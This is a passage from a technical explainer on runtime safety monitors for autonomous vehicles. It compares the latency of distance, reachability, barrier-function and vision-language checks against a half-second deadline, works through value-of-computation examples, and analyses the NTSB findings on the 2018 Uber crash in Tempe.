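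The researchers divide this chain into segments. A local segment runs from when a computer receives a message to when it sends the result, and a remote segment covers the network between computers. Each segment has its own deadline, and the sum of these deadlines must not exceed the limit for the whole chain. When a segment runs late, an exception handler either supplies a usable substitute, so that the next segment can continue normally, or cancels the output and passes the miss on. An unrecovered miss counts against the weakly-hard requirement for the whole chain.

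The handler also takes time to run, so the timer has to expire before the segment's deadline. If it took up to 10 ms to send the brake command after a timeout, the timer for the monitor's 0.50 seconds would have to expire at 0.49 seconds.

Supervision of this kind adds little overhead. On one computer, it added at most 86 microseconds to each message, in a chain that ran about every 120 ms. A whole segment took much less time than the sum of the times for its programs and messages, so separate limits for each would have overestimated the delay. Between computers, the receiver cannot detect when the sender started, so it calculates when the next message is due from the previous one and the regular interval. This requires synchronised clocks.

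TIER IV's *Design Overview* describes a similar timeout for Autoware that would cover the whole path from the sensors to the brakes, but states that the design has not been implemented. The timeout's deadline is set to the shortest value needed anywhere the vehicle is meant to operate, and does not change with speed.

A supervisor also needs the age of its data. In Saito and colleagues' earlier design, the combining step marked its output with the time of combination, so later programs no longer had the exposure time. An image that had waited 100 ms would have seemed new, although a car at 50 km/h would have moved 1.4 m in that time. The newer design passes the exposure time along the whole chain, so a monitor can calculate how much time remains, including any left over from perception finishing early.

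Moller and colleagues run the planner's monitor on a separate processor with a real-time operating system. The monitor waits up to a set time for the next trajectory. If none arrives, it gives a negative verdict, whether the planner has crashed or is merely slow. If one arrives in time, the monitor checks it against the vehicle's physical limits.

In a comparison over 800 trajectories, these checks averaged 1.10 ms and never took more than 1.20 ms. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 ms, but its slowest check took 1.53 ms. The slower processor is better for a monitor with a deadline because its slowest check is quicker and its timing is more predictable. These figures exclude message delivery time, which fluctuated under heavy traffic. The researchers tested the time limit by inserting gaps between recorded trajectories. The monitor detected the gaps and logged warnings but had no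 fallback to trigger yet.

### What happens when no verdict arrives

When the timer expires, the system can trigger the fallback, keep the last verdict or let the planned action proceed.

Triggering the fallback is the right default at the last safe moment, when a wrong guess could make a collision unavoidable. Triggering it after every missed cycle would brake the car too often. If a monitor gives ten verdicts a second and misses 1 in 1,000, the car would brake 36 times an hour. The system can instead tolerate isolated misses and brake when there are more than the weakly-hard requirement allows, or when the last safe moment arrives, whichever comes first.

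Keeping the last verdict is defensible for a short time, while the facts behind it still hold. Huang and colleagues ran SimLingo, a driving model, in a simulator with a 500 ms limit that was too short for it. The simulated car repeated its last command whenever a plan was late, and it collided on 80 to 90% of routes. In another test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but let the model keep planning with the current speed and position, and collision rates stayed close to normal.

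These experiments concern plans, but a similar distinction applies to verdicts. The verdict "holding 50 km/h is safe" can soon become false as the car nears an object, while "the lane is clear for the next 25 m" stays useful for longer, because the system can subtract the distance travelled since the image was taken and allow for anything that might have entered the lane.

A stored verdict still needs an expiry time. Huang and colleagues delayed one model's plans by an extra second on the real vehicle, and it completed all three trips. With two extra seconds of delay, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. The vehicle drove at no more than 4 m/s. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so its verdicts are likely to expire much sooner.

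Letting the action proceed is reasonable if another safeguard covers the same hazard, such as a distance check that can brake the car by itself. It is also reasonable if the action is safer than waiting. For example, a command to brake for a pedestrian should not wait for a monitor's approval. But if the car approaching the unidentified object had no other safeguard, this default would leave it unprotected whenever the object was hard to judge.

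The system also needs a policy for checks that don't finish on time. Xu and colleagues describe two: one stops a late task at once, and the other lets it finish and skips the next one. Stopping the task frees the processor to examine a newer image, but a check that always takes slightly longer than its cycle would never produce a verdict. Under the second policy, it would produce one every two cycles. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a model called ORION needed about a second for each plan and missed every deadline, and the car never left the start.

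### When the monitor slows the system it supervises

A monitor that shares a processor with the driving software can itself cause delays. Liu and colleagues ran three perception networks on one GPU to detect objects, find lanes and label the areas of the image. Each network took between 257 and 366 ms on average, but the combined result came almost two seconds after the camera took the image. The networks could not keep up with the camera, and some were processing outdated images. Once a dispatcher coordinated the networks and skipped those images, the delay fell to 434 ms. A monitor with its own network would add a fourth task to such a GPU.

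Using several networks to check each other makes the time limit harder to meet. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) mentions an ISO/IEC technical report, TR 5469, that proposes running different networks on the same task and combining their outputs by vote. This can make the result more reliable, but the extra networks need computing time, and a vote that includes all of them has to wait for the slowest.

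If a monitor's slow check lengthened perception from 0.20 to 0.30 seconds, the car would detect every object 0.10 seconds later, and the monitor's own allowance would fall to 0.40 seconds. An extra 0.10 seconds can matter a great deal. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulator tests in which driving networks completed more than 90% of routes with up to 0.10 seconds of added delay, but fewer than 10% with 0.20 seconds.

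One remedy is to control which task runs first. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) describes a network that had to respond 1,000 times a second. When four other programs competed for the same processor core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Real-time priority, which lets a program run ahead of ordinary ones, solved the problem. In a car, however, giving a slow check the highest priority would make the driving software wait. The timer and the brake command need very little computing time, so they should come first, followed by the driving software and then the slow check.

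The slow check then needs reserved time, or it might never run in a busy scene. If the system reserves 20 ms of every 100 ms cycle, the monitor gets 100 ms of computing time within its 0.50 seconds. On a GPU that cannot interrupt its work, engineers also have to split the check into pieces that each fit into 20 ms.

Separate hardware gives stronger protection. In the medical device tests, the network averaged 104 ms on a heavily loaded main processor, but less than 11 ms on the GPU under the same load. Saito and colleagues moved their less urgent perception programs to a second chip, which let them keep the whole chain from the main perception network to the planner on the first.

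The separation has to cover everything the monitor needs. *A RISC-V Multicore and GPU SoC Platform with a Qualifiable Software Stack* (2025) describes two image-processing programs that ran in separate partitions, isolated by software. When both used the same GPU, one took over five times as long as it did alone. In the other combinations, the slowdown was at most 20%. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found that even a program with its own processor core could be delayed, because it shared the operating system, drivers and memory with other programs. Running the whole processing loop on the GPU avoided these delays.

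A processor dedicated to the monitor may also slow down between checks. In the tests for fusion reactors, one network took 89 microseconds when it ran 1,000 times a second but 228 microseconds at 400 times a second, because the processor core slowed down under the lighter load. Engineers therefore need to time a monitor at the rate it will run in the car, since a continuous test could make it seem faster than it is.

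## Kinds of check and the time each takes

The monitor has 0.50 seconds. Comparing distances and speeds takes only about a millisecond, but a model that writes out its reasoning can take several seconds, which is far too long.

### Distance and rule checks

A distance check, such as the RSS rule, tests whether the car can still stop in time. A rule check compares a plan with fixed limits, such as the speed limit or the maximum sideways acceleration. Both need only a short calculation. A monitor could repeat Moller and colleagues' check of acceleration and turning limits about 400 times in 0.50 seconds.

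These checks catch driving software that follows too closely or would continue until it is too late to brake. They depend on the perception system's output. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that a collision check may fail when perception misses a road user or when someone reacts to the car unexpectedly.

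They also depend on parameters that engineers choose beforehand. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that settings for dry asphalt are unsafe on ice, while those cautious enough for ice would severely restrict driving on dry asphalt. Its simulations use friction coefficients of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow. Multiplying the coefficient by gravitational acceleration gives the maximum deceleration, so the braking distances from 50 km/h are about 12, 25 and 49 m. On snow, a distance check with the dry-road setting would let a car at that speed continue towards an object 30 m ahead, although it could no longer stop in time.

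### Reachability checks and control barrier functions

A reachability check computes every state the car could be in after a short time, then tests whether any of them is unsafe. Suppose the measured distance of 30 m to an object could be wrong by 0.5 m, and the driving software could do anything from braking at 7 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². In the worst case, after half a second the car is 22.3 m from the object and moving at 14.9 m/s. It would need 15.8 m to stop, so the monitor can let the software continue for that half second. After a full second, the car could be 14.6 m away and moving at 15.9 m/s, and it would need 18.0 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to intervene before the full second has passed, unless a new measurement rules out the worst case.

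Reachability analysis computes the set of states a system could enter within a given time and checks whether any are unsafe. For one car on a straight road, this takes little more computation than a distance check. The method becomes useful when steering, several road users and uncertain measurements all matter at once, but each adds to the computation. It has no typical latency, because the time depends on the number of variables, the length of the prediction and the precision of the result. Some versions start with a coarse set that is certainly too large and refine it while time remains. If the deadline arrives early, the coarse set is still safe to use, though more likely to cause a false alarm.

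Predicting far ahead also causes false alarms. A pedestrian who can walk at 2.8 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 5.6 m after two seconds, and an area that size is enough to block most streets.

A control barrier function limits each command according to how much room is left. For the car approaching the object, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after hard braking:

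h = d − v²/2a

The car can still stop as long as h is not negative. The monitor also limits how fast h may shrink. In each second, it may fall at a rate of at most γh, where γ (the Greek letter gamma) is a constant that the designer chooses. For this function, the limit on the commanded acceleration u works out as

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ set to 1 per second, the car at 30 m may still accelerate at up to 1.2 m/s². If it is still travelling at 50 km/h at 27.7 m, it may no longer accelerate. At that speed, it must brake at 3.5 m/s² at 20.8 m and fully at 13.8 m, where h reaches zero. The car therefore slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last safe moment, but it also starts slowing earlier for harmless objects. A larger γ delays the intervention.

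For a single object and a single command, the monitor only has to compare two numbers. With steering and several objects, it usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one the driving software issued. Yang and colleagues run a controller that solves a larger problem of this general kind 20 times a second, which leaves 50 ms for each solution. Barrier functions and reachability checks, like distance checks, don't protect against an object that perception has missed, and none of them distinguishes cardboard from concrete.

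### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Perception networks are least reliable on images unlike their training data, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to flag such images. In one common design, a network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Engineers store the embeddings of many ordinary driving images. During driving, the detector measures how far a new embedding is from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

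A check for inputs unlike the training data could flag an object ahead even if the driving software confidently labels it harmless. But it would flag cardboard and concrete equally, since both may be unfamiliar. It would probably miss a child running into the road, because the training data contains plenty of children and roads.

The threshold also produces regular false alarms. If it lets 99% of ordinary images pass, a camera taking ten images a second will trigger a false alarm about every ten seconds. Alarms this frequent are better used to start a slower check than to apply the brakes. AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector with a slow language model, uses them this way.

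A detector adds only the time for a comparison if it reuses an embedding that perception has already computed. A detector with its own network also needs time for a full pass through that network, and it competes for the GPU. Each of the perception networks that Liu and colleagues ran together on one GPU would have used more than half of the monitor's time allowance.

### A one-word verdict from a vision-language model

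A vision-language model can judge the scene and the plan together. In Marques and colleagues' monitor, the model receives a front-camera image with the planned trajectory drawn on it, and a prompt to classify the plan as "safe" or "unsafe". The model can process the image and the prompt in parallel, and does not have to write any reasoning before answering.

In their own answers, two open models with about eight billion parameters each missed most of the collisions in a test on simulated trajectories. Qwen3-VL flagged 4.6% of the trajectories that would have ended in a collision, and Cosmos-Reason2 flagged 39.1%.

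The researchers therefore added conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing an alarm threshold. It needs a set of examples whose outcomes are known. A small classifier reads the model's internal state just before the answer and estimates the probability of a collision. For every example that did end in a collision, the method computes a score of one minus that probability, so a high score means the classifier was confidently wrong. With n such examples and an acceptable miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position

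k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

when the scores are in ascending order. The monitor raises an alarm if the score of a new trajectory is no higher than the threshold. If the new trajectory is unsafe and comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lies above the threshold is then at most α.

Some scenes are harder to judge than others, so the researchers first estimate a threshold from similar scenes. They then rank that estimate's errors on a separate set of 856 unsafe images. With α set to 10%, they took the correction from the 772nd smallest error.

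The monitor is therefore guaranteed to miss at most 10% of unsafe trajectories, whatever the quality of the model or the planner. This limit is an average over all unsafe trajectories, so the monitor could miss far more than 10% of one type. The guarantee does not limit false alarms.

The guarantee requires the examples and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Driving video fails this condition because neighbouring images are nearly identical. The 40,455 images came from only 90 simulated drives, and the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration. The researchers acknowledge both problems. Their results show how the monitor performed in one simulator but do not confirm that the guarantee holds on a real road.

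On 15,321 test images, the monitor flagged 89.6% of unsafe trajectories with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos, close to the target of 90%. But it raised false alarms on 51.8% of safe trajectories with Qwen and 44.5% with Cosmos. Only about one in four alarms with Qwen was correct, even in scenarios designed to be dangerous. At ten images a second, false alarms on half the safe images would mean about five false alarms a second in ordinary driving. In many cases the monitor could rule out neither "safe" nor "unsafe", and the researchers suggest that these cases could trigger a different response. For example, the car might slow down gently, and brake hard only when the monitor rules out "safe".

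The test also counts as successes some alarms that would come too late to prevent a collision. It labels a trajectory unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds leads to a collision, so an alarm 0.5 seconds before impact counts. A car at 50 km/h has to start braking hard about one second before it would hit the object.

Marques and colleagues report no run time. The closest measurements come from Yang and colleagues, who timed several sizes of Qwen3-VL as it produced four short labels for the weather, road surface and lighting. The model with eight billion parameters took 1.30 seconds and got all four labels right for 42.5% of images. The one with two billion took 0.69 seconds but got all four right for only 8.6%. Reading the model's internal state before it writes anything should be quicker than waiting for four labels, but it is not yet known whether this would fit into 0.50 seconds on a car's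 computer.

### Models that reason in text

A model that reasons before it answers can consider circumstances that the other checks ignore. It might infer from a worker beside a row of cones, for example, that the lane is closed. Reasoning in text is much weaker on geometry. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, warn that a plausible chain of thought can be unsafe if it puts a pedestrian in the wrong place or overlooks a blind spot. The written reasoning may also have little effect on what the model then does.

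Their survey, by researchers at NVIDIA, covers 130 methods and gives rough latencies for three ways of using them:

- about 50 ms for a model that has learned from reasoning during training but answers in a single pass;
- about 100 to 300 ms for an adaptive system, which reasons at length only in difficult scenes;
- 500 ms or more for a system that also consults a memory, external tools or other vehicles.

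The survey cites no measurements for these ranges, and most of the systems in its own tables are slower. One of them, *AdaThinkDrive* (2025), reasons only in difficult scenes and takes 0.74 seconds on average to plan the next four seconds of driving. That is 14% less than a version that always reasons (about 0.86 seconds) and 9% more than one that never does (about 0.68 seconds). Even the version that never reasons takes more than ten times as long as the survey's figure for a single pass. The average also understates the time the model takes in difficult scenes, which matter most to a monitor.

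Another system in the survey, OneVL, replaces written reasoning with six internal positions that carry similar information. This cuts the time per plan from 6.58 to 4.46 seconds, with a slightly better driving score. A version with a small output network takes 0.24 seconds, so some designs reach the survey's range for adaptive systems.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that writes a chain of thought and then produces a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. The model starts from random values and refines the whole trajectory in ten steps, which is much faster than writing it as 128 tokens of text. NVIDIA reports a latency of 99 ms in road tests.

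In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed the openly available version on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Preparing the 16 camera images and the other inputs took about 0.25 seconds before the model started. The hardware and software differed from those in NVIDIA's road tests, so neither figure disproves the other. But if a designer relied on 99 ms and then ran the open version on a similar computer, preparing the inputs would take up half the monitor's time allowance.

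Jeon and colleagues also found that much of the time was avoidable. The model normally writes a separate chain of thought for each trajectory it proposes. The researchers made it write a single one for all the trajectories, which barely reduced their variety. They also reserved memory in advance and recorded the sequence of GPU commands, so that the computer could replay them instead of issuing each one again. Together, the changes cut latency by up to 69%.

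All of these models plan a route. A monitor only has to judge one, so it could leave out the trajectory, but it would still have to process the images and write the reasoning. At the 20 milliseconds per token assumed earlier, 0.50 seconds would allow 25 tokens of reasoning if processing the images took no time.

### A slow model that sets the limits in advance

A model that is too slow to judge objects can still assess conditions that change slowly. In *VLM-CASE*, a vision-language model uses a front-camera image every two seconds to label the road surface, the weather, the time of day and any artificial lighting. A table converts these labels into a number for friction and a number for visibility. These numbers set the limits for a controller that runs 20 times a second without waiting for the model.

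The limits build on the RSS distance. The car's assumed braking becomes the smaller of what the brakes and the road surface can provide. Poor visibility adds an extra distance

Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

where o is the visibility, from 0 to 1, and d₀ and τ set a fixed buffer and one that grows with speed. The exponent α, which has nothing to do with the miss rate above, is at most 1 and controls how quickly the margin grows as visibility falls. In perfect visibility the extra distance is zero.

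Braking and steering also share the available friction. On snow, the tyres can provide a total acceleration of about 2.0 m/s². If a bend requires 1.5 m/s² sideways, only about 1.3 m/s² remains for braking. The controller therefore slows down before the bend, where more friction is available for braking.

The researchers tested the system in a simulator, driving behind a car that braked hard to a stop on dry, wet and snowy roads. The system completed all 54 runs safely. The same controller with its limits fixed for good conditions succeeded in 82% of runs, but in only half of those on snow, where most failures involved sliding out of the lane. In a separate test at constant speed, the average gap to the car ahead was 24 m on a clear day and 48 m on an unlit night.

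The limits are reliable only if the labels are correct. After training on simulator images, the model got all four labels right for 98.3% of test images from the same simulator, but if it mistakes snow for a dry road, the controller will assume four times the actual friction. The labels can also be out of date. The model takes 1.18 seconds to label an image, so if the road changes just after it has received one, more than three seconds can pass before the limits change. At 50 km/h, the car covers 44 m in that time. Each test run used a single set of conditions, so the experiments provide little evidence about sudden changes such as a patch of ice.

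The labels do not describe objects, so this system could not distinguish cardboard from concrete either. But it could make the distance check more accurate by supplying a realistic deceleration before the object comes into view.

### Checks with adjustable depth

The monitor's allowance is 0.50 seconds in the main example but only 0.23 seconds in the 100 km/h example. A check that always takes 0.40 seconds would finish in time in the first case but not in the second. Some networks can instead do more or less work on the same image.

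An early-exit network produces outputs partway through its computation as well as at the end. Suppose a network takes 0.45 seconds to run in full and also produces outputs after 0.15 and 0.30 seconds. If the monitor has 0.23 seconds, it can use the first output, and if it has 0.50 seconds, it can wait for the last. Engineers have to set a separate alarm threshold for each output because the early ones are usually less accurate.

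Many early-exit networks stop once their confidence is high enough, which lowers the average time but does little to help a monitor meet its deadline. An unfamiliar object is likely to keep confidence low, so the network would run to the end in the scenes that matter most. A monitor needs an exit that depends on the clock as well as on confidence, and a rule for what to do if confidence is still low when time runs out.

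Reducing the image resolution also saves time. Many vision models divide an image into small patches, and Jeon and colleagues describe patches of 14 by 14 pixels in Alpamayo. An image of 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 4,700 of them. Halving the width and height leaves about 1,200 to process, but small objects become harder to recognise. With a camera that sees 60 degrees across, an object half a metre wide at 30 m is about 18 pixels wide in the full image and 9 in the smaller one, which is narrower than a patch. A monitor could keep the full resolution around the object and reduce the rest.

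Using fewer steps is another way to save time in models that refine a trajectory step by step. In Alpamayo, latency also depends on the number of candidate trajectories and the length of the chain of thought.

D3, which Gog, Kalra and colleagues presented in 2022, is an early system for choosing the setting across a complete set of driving software. As the surroundings change, it computes a new deadline and passes it to the components, which can then switch between faster and more accurate methods. If a component still misses its deadline, D3 runs a handler that developers wrote for that case, much as ordinary programs handle errors. In driving scenarios covering 50 km, the researchers recorded 68% fewer collisions with D3 than with earlier ways of running such software.

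That result supports letting deadlines change with the scene, but it comes from detectors and planners that predate current vision-language models, so it isn't evidence that a language model can adapt in the same way. The multi-resolution driving network from 2026, mentioned earlier for its delay tests, is a single network that trades accuracy for speed by changing the resolution of its input.

### Accuracy when the answer arrives

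Engineers choosing between a fast setting and an accurate one need a measure that includes the delay. They usually test a detector by comparing its answer with the image it received, but the scene changes before the answer is ready. In 2021, Gog, Kalra and colleagues proposed timely accuracy, which compares the answer with the scene at the time the answer arrives. They introduced the measure with Pylot, a platform for testing how latency and accuracy affect driving.

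Suppose one detector takes 50 ms to locate an object to within 1 m, and another takes 400 ms to locate it to within 0.2 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.7 m during the first delay and 5.6 m during the second. Without a correction for the car's movement, the first answer is wrong by up to 1.7 m when it arrives, and the second by up to 5.8 m. The slower detector therefore scores better on the ordinary test but worse on timely accuracy, which includes the error caused by the delay.

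The car can correct for its own movement if it has the time the image was taken, but correcting for a pedestrian who has since changed direction is harder. An answer about what something is made of, such as concrete, will almost certainly still be correct 0.4 seconds later. A delay therefore lowers timely accuracy much more for judgements of position than for judgements of material.

Even this measure overstates how well a monitor performs, because a correct verdict can arrive after the last safe moment to act. A fair test of Marques and colleagues' monitor would count an alarm only if the fallback could still prevent the collision.

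### The checks against half a second

The table compares the time each check takes with the monitor's 0.50 seconds. The researchers used different computers. Most of the figures are averages, so the slowest cases would take longer.

| Check | Latency | Fits into 0.50 s? | What it can show about the object ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or rule check | About 0.001 s (Moller and colleagues) | Yes | Whether the car can still stop |
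| Control barrier function | Less than the 0.05 s available for a larger problem (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | How hard the car must brake now |
| Reachability check | Depends on the variables and the length of the prediction | Yes, if it can stop early with a usable result | Whether any possible movement could lead to a collision |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | One comparison, or a full pass through a network | Usually | Whether it is unlike the training data |
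| One-word verdict with a conformal threshold | Not reported (Marques and colleagues) | Unknown | Whether driving on is likely to cause a collision |
| Four short labels from a vision-language model | 0.69 to 1.30 s (Yang and colleagues) | No, but it can set limits in advance | Nothing directly, only the road and visibility |
| Reasoning in internal states | 0.24 s with a small output network, otherwise 4.46 s (OneVL, in Tang and colleagues) | Only with the small output network | Possibly what it is and how to respond |
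| Adaptive reasoning in text | 0.74 s on average (*AdaThinkDrive*) | No | Possibly what it is and how to respond |
| Full reasoning in text | 6.58 s (OneVL's comparison model, in Tang and colleagues) | No | Possibly what it is and how to respond, with reasons a person can read |

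## Deciding when to stop checking and act

A check may not be worth running even if it fits within the monitor's 0.50 seconds, because its result might not change what the car does, or the delay might do more harm than the check prevents. In the 1980s, AI researchers developed a general rule for deciding whether a computation is worth running. The rule treats computing as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks.

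### The value of further checking

The rule is to continue checking while the expected gain exceeds the expected cost of the delay. Let L₀ be the expected loss if the system takes the best action available now. Let L(t) be the expected loss if it first checks for a further time t and then takes whichever action looks best, including any harm from the wait. The value of the extra checking is

V(t) = L₀ − L(t)

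The system should stop checking and act once V(t) is zero or negative for every possible t. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) call V(t) the expected value of computation in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who applied the same idea to game-playing programs, call it the value of computation.

The condition covers every possible t because looking only one step ahead can end a check too soon. If a check gives no output until it has run for 0.40 seconds, the first 0.10 seconds have no value on their own, but the whole check may be well worth running.

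Checking also has no value if it cannot change the action. Horvitz and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Ventilating her needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia, while leaving respiratory failure untreated could lead to cardiac arrest. The two options are equally good at some probability of respiratory failure, and above that threshold she should go on the ventilator.

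The program computes upper and lower bounds on the probability and gradually narrows them. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. The full calculation had 144 parts of about 12 seconds each, so it would have taken nearly half an hour. But once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the recommendation can't change, and the program can stop even if the probability is still very uncertain. In sample runs, the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished.

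### A fast check and a slow check compared

Suppose the object ahead of the car has a 0.2 probability of being a hazard. Missing a hazard counts as a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and a needless stop as a loss of 5. A fast check catches 90% of hazards and raises false alarms for 30% of harmless objects. A slow check catches 97% of hazards and raises false alarms for 5% of harmless objects. With the fast check, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.0 from missed hazards and 0.8 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.2 from needless stops.

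| Choice | Loss from missed hazards | Loss from needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on without checking | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Brake at once without checking | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fast check | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Slow check | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without a check, the car should brake, because the probability of a hazard is well above 4.8% (5/105), the threshold at which braking and driving on have the same expected loss. The fast check is therefore worth only 0.8, the difference between 4.0 and 3.2. The slow check is worth 3.2 if it always finishes in time.

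If the slow check sometimes overruns, which check is better depends on what the car does when it has no verdict by the deadline. If the car drives on, an overrun counts as a miss whenever the hazard is real, so each overrun has an expected loss of 20 instead of 0.8. When a share q of the slow checks overrun, the overall expected loss is 0.8 + 19.2q, which reaches the fast check's 3.2 when q is 12.5%. If the car brakes instead, each overrun has an expected loss of 4.0, the overall expected loss is 0.8 + 3.2q, and the slow check remains better until 75% of its runs are late.

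A third option is to run both checks in parallel and use the fast check's result if the slow one is late. An overrun then means a loss of 3.2, so running both is never worse than running the fast check alone, as long as the two checks do not slow each other down.

These figures assume that overruns are equally likely for real hazards and harmless objects. In practice, complicated scenes may be both slower to check and more dangerous. If 40% of the objects in the overrun cases were real hazards, instead of 20%, a car that drove on after an overrun would do better with the slow check only at overrun rates below about 6%. A car that braked would do better with the slow check at any overrun rate, because more of its stops would be necessary.

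### Algorithms that can stop early

The slow check in this example gives either a complete verdict or none. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) proposed a kind of program that can stop at any point and still return an answer, and whose answers improve the longer it runs. They named it an anytime algorithm. Their example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Some objects leave the robot more time than others, so a method with a fixed running time is too slow for some and leaves time unused on the rest.

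A performance profile shows how the value of an answer grows with computing time. For the slow check, the value is zero until the check finishes, then jumps to its final level. Many anytime algorithms improve their answers quickly at first and more slowly later. The early-exit networks described above come close to this pattern, but they can stop only at certain points.

Profiles also help when a monitor has to judge several things at once. Suppose it must judge the object ahead within 0.50 seconds and a pedestrian further away within 0.80 seconds. Dean and Boddy's method plans backwards from the later deadline. It gives the last 0.30 seconds to the pedestrian, because the deadline for the object has passed by then. It then divides the first 0.50 seconds into small slices and gives each one to whichever judgement would improve more. If both judgements have the same profile with diminishing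 returns, each gets 0.40 seconds in total. The method assumes that the responses are independent, but in a car one brake command may deal with both hazards.

Dean and Boddy also allow for responses that take different lengths of time. Deliberation must end when the currently preferred response has to begin, so the deadline changes if the preference changes. If the monitor's preferred response at 50 km/h changes from hard braking to gentle braking, the deadline becomes 1.3 seconds earlier and may already have passed.

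Later work by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished two types of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any moment without warning. A contract algorithm must be given its time limit at the start, and may return nothing useful if it is stopped earlier. A network whose image resolution the monitor sets beforehand is a contract algorithm. It works for the car as long as the deadline stays fixed, but a cyclist who swerves into the lane could bring the deadline forward.

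Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with twice as much time each round, makes it interruptible. A monitor could run the algorithm for 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and then 0.24 seconds, which add up to 0.45. If it has to stop at 0.50 seconds, it can use the answer from the 0.24-second run, but just before 0.45 seconds that run is unfinished and the monitor has to use the answer from the 0.12-second run. In the worst case, the answer is only as good as one from a single run lasting about a quarter of the elapsed time.

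### The cost of deciding how long to check

Estimating V(t) also takes time. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) divide the total time between solving the problem and metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to solve it. They include the time it takes to work out the best division. In principle, a system could also calculate how long to spend working out that division.

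Dean and Boddy assume that scheduling takes negligible time, which is reasonable if there are only a few events to consider. But the scheduling time may not be negligible for a monitor. If the monitor spent 20 ms of every 100 ms cycle deciding whether to continue, it would lose 0.10 of its 0.50 seconds.

Horvitz and colleagues suggest doing the analysis in advance when its overhead would be too high. For a car, engineers could calculate the best choice for many combinations of speed, distance and current estimate, and store the results in a table. The monitor would then only need to look up whether to brake, drive on or keep checking.

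### One second of waiting in Tempe

A fixed wait before braking can leave a car too little time to stop. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | Speed | What the system recorded or did |
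|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detected her, classified as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The classification changed to bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | It changed back to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around it |
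| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | It changed to bicycle, fully in the car's path, and the system began suppressing braking |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

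The one-second suppression was deliberate. Uber told investigators it had been concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the suppression began whenever preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

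If avoiding a collision already required more braking than the system allowed, waiting another second made it even harder to avoid. The wait could help only if the alarm was false, the object moved away, the system found a path around it or the operator intervened. But no alert sounded when the wait began, and the operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

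The example above sets the harm of a needless stop at 5 and that of a miss at 100. With those values, waiting until a collision can no longer be prevented is worthwhile only if more than 95% of the alarms are false. Uber's developers may have expected a false-alarm rate near that level from an unfinished system, but the NTSB's reports give no figure. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. This makes concern about needless braking understandable, although the reports do not indicate whether such braking caused any of these collisions.

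The suppression was only one cause of the late response. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. Increasing the deceleration gradually, at 5 m/s³, adds about 0.7 seconds, so the last safe moment to begin a complete stop was roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. The system first detected her about 3.5 seconds before that moment but did not identify the danger until 0.9 seconds after it.

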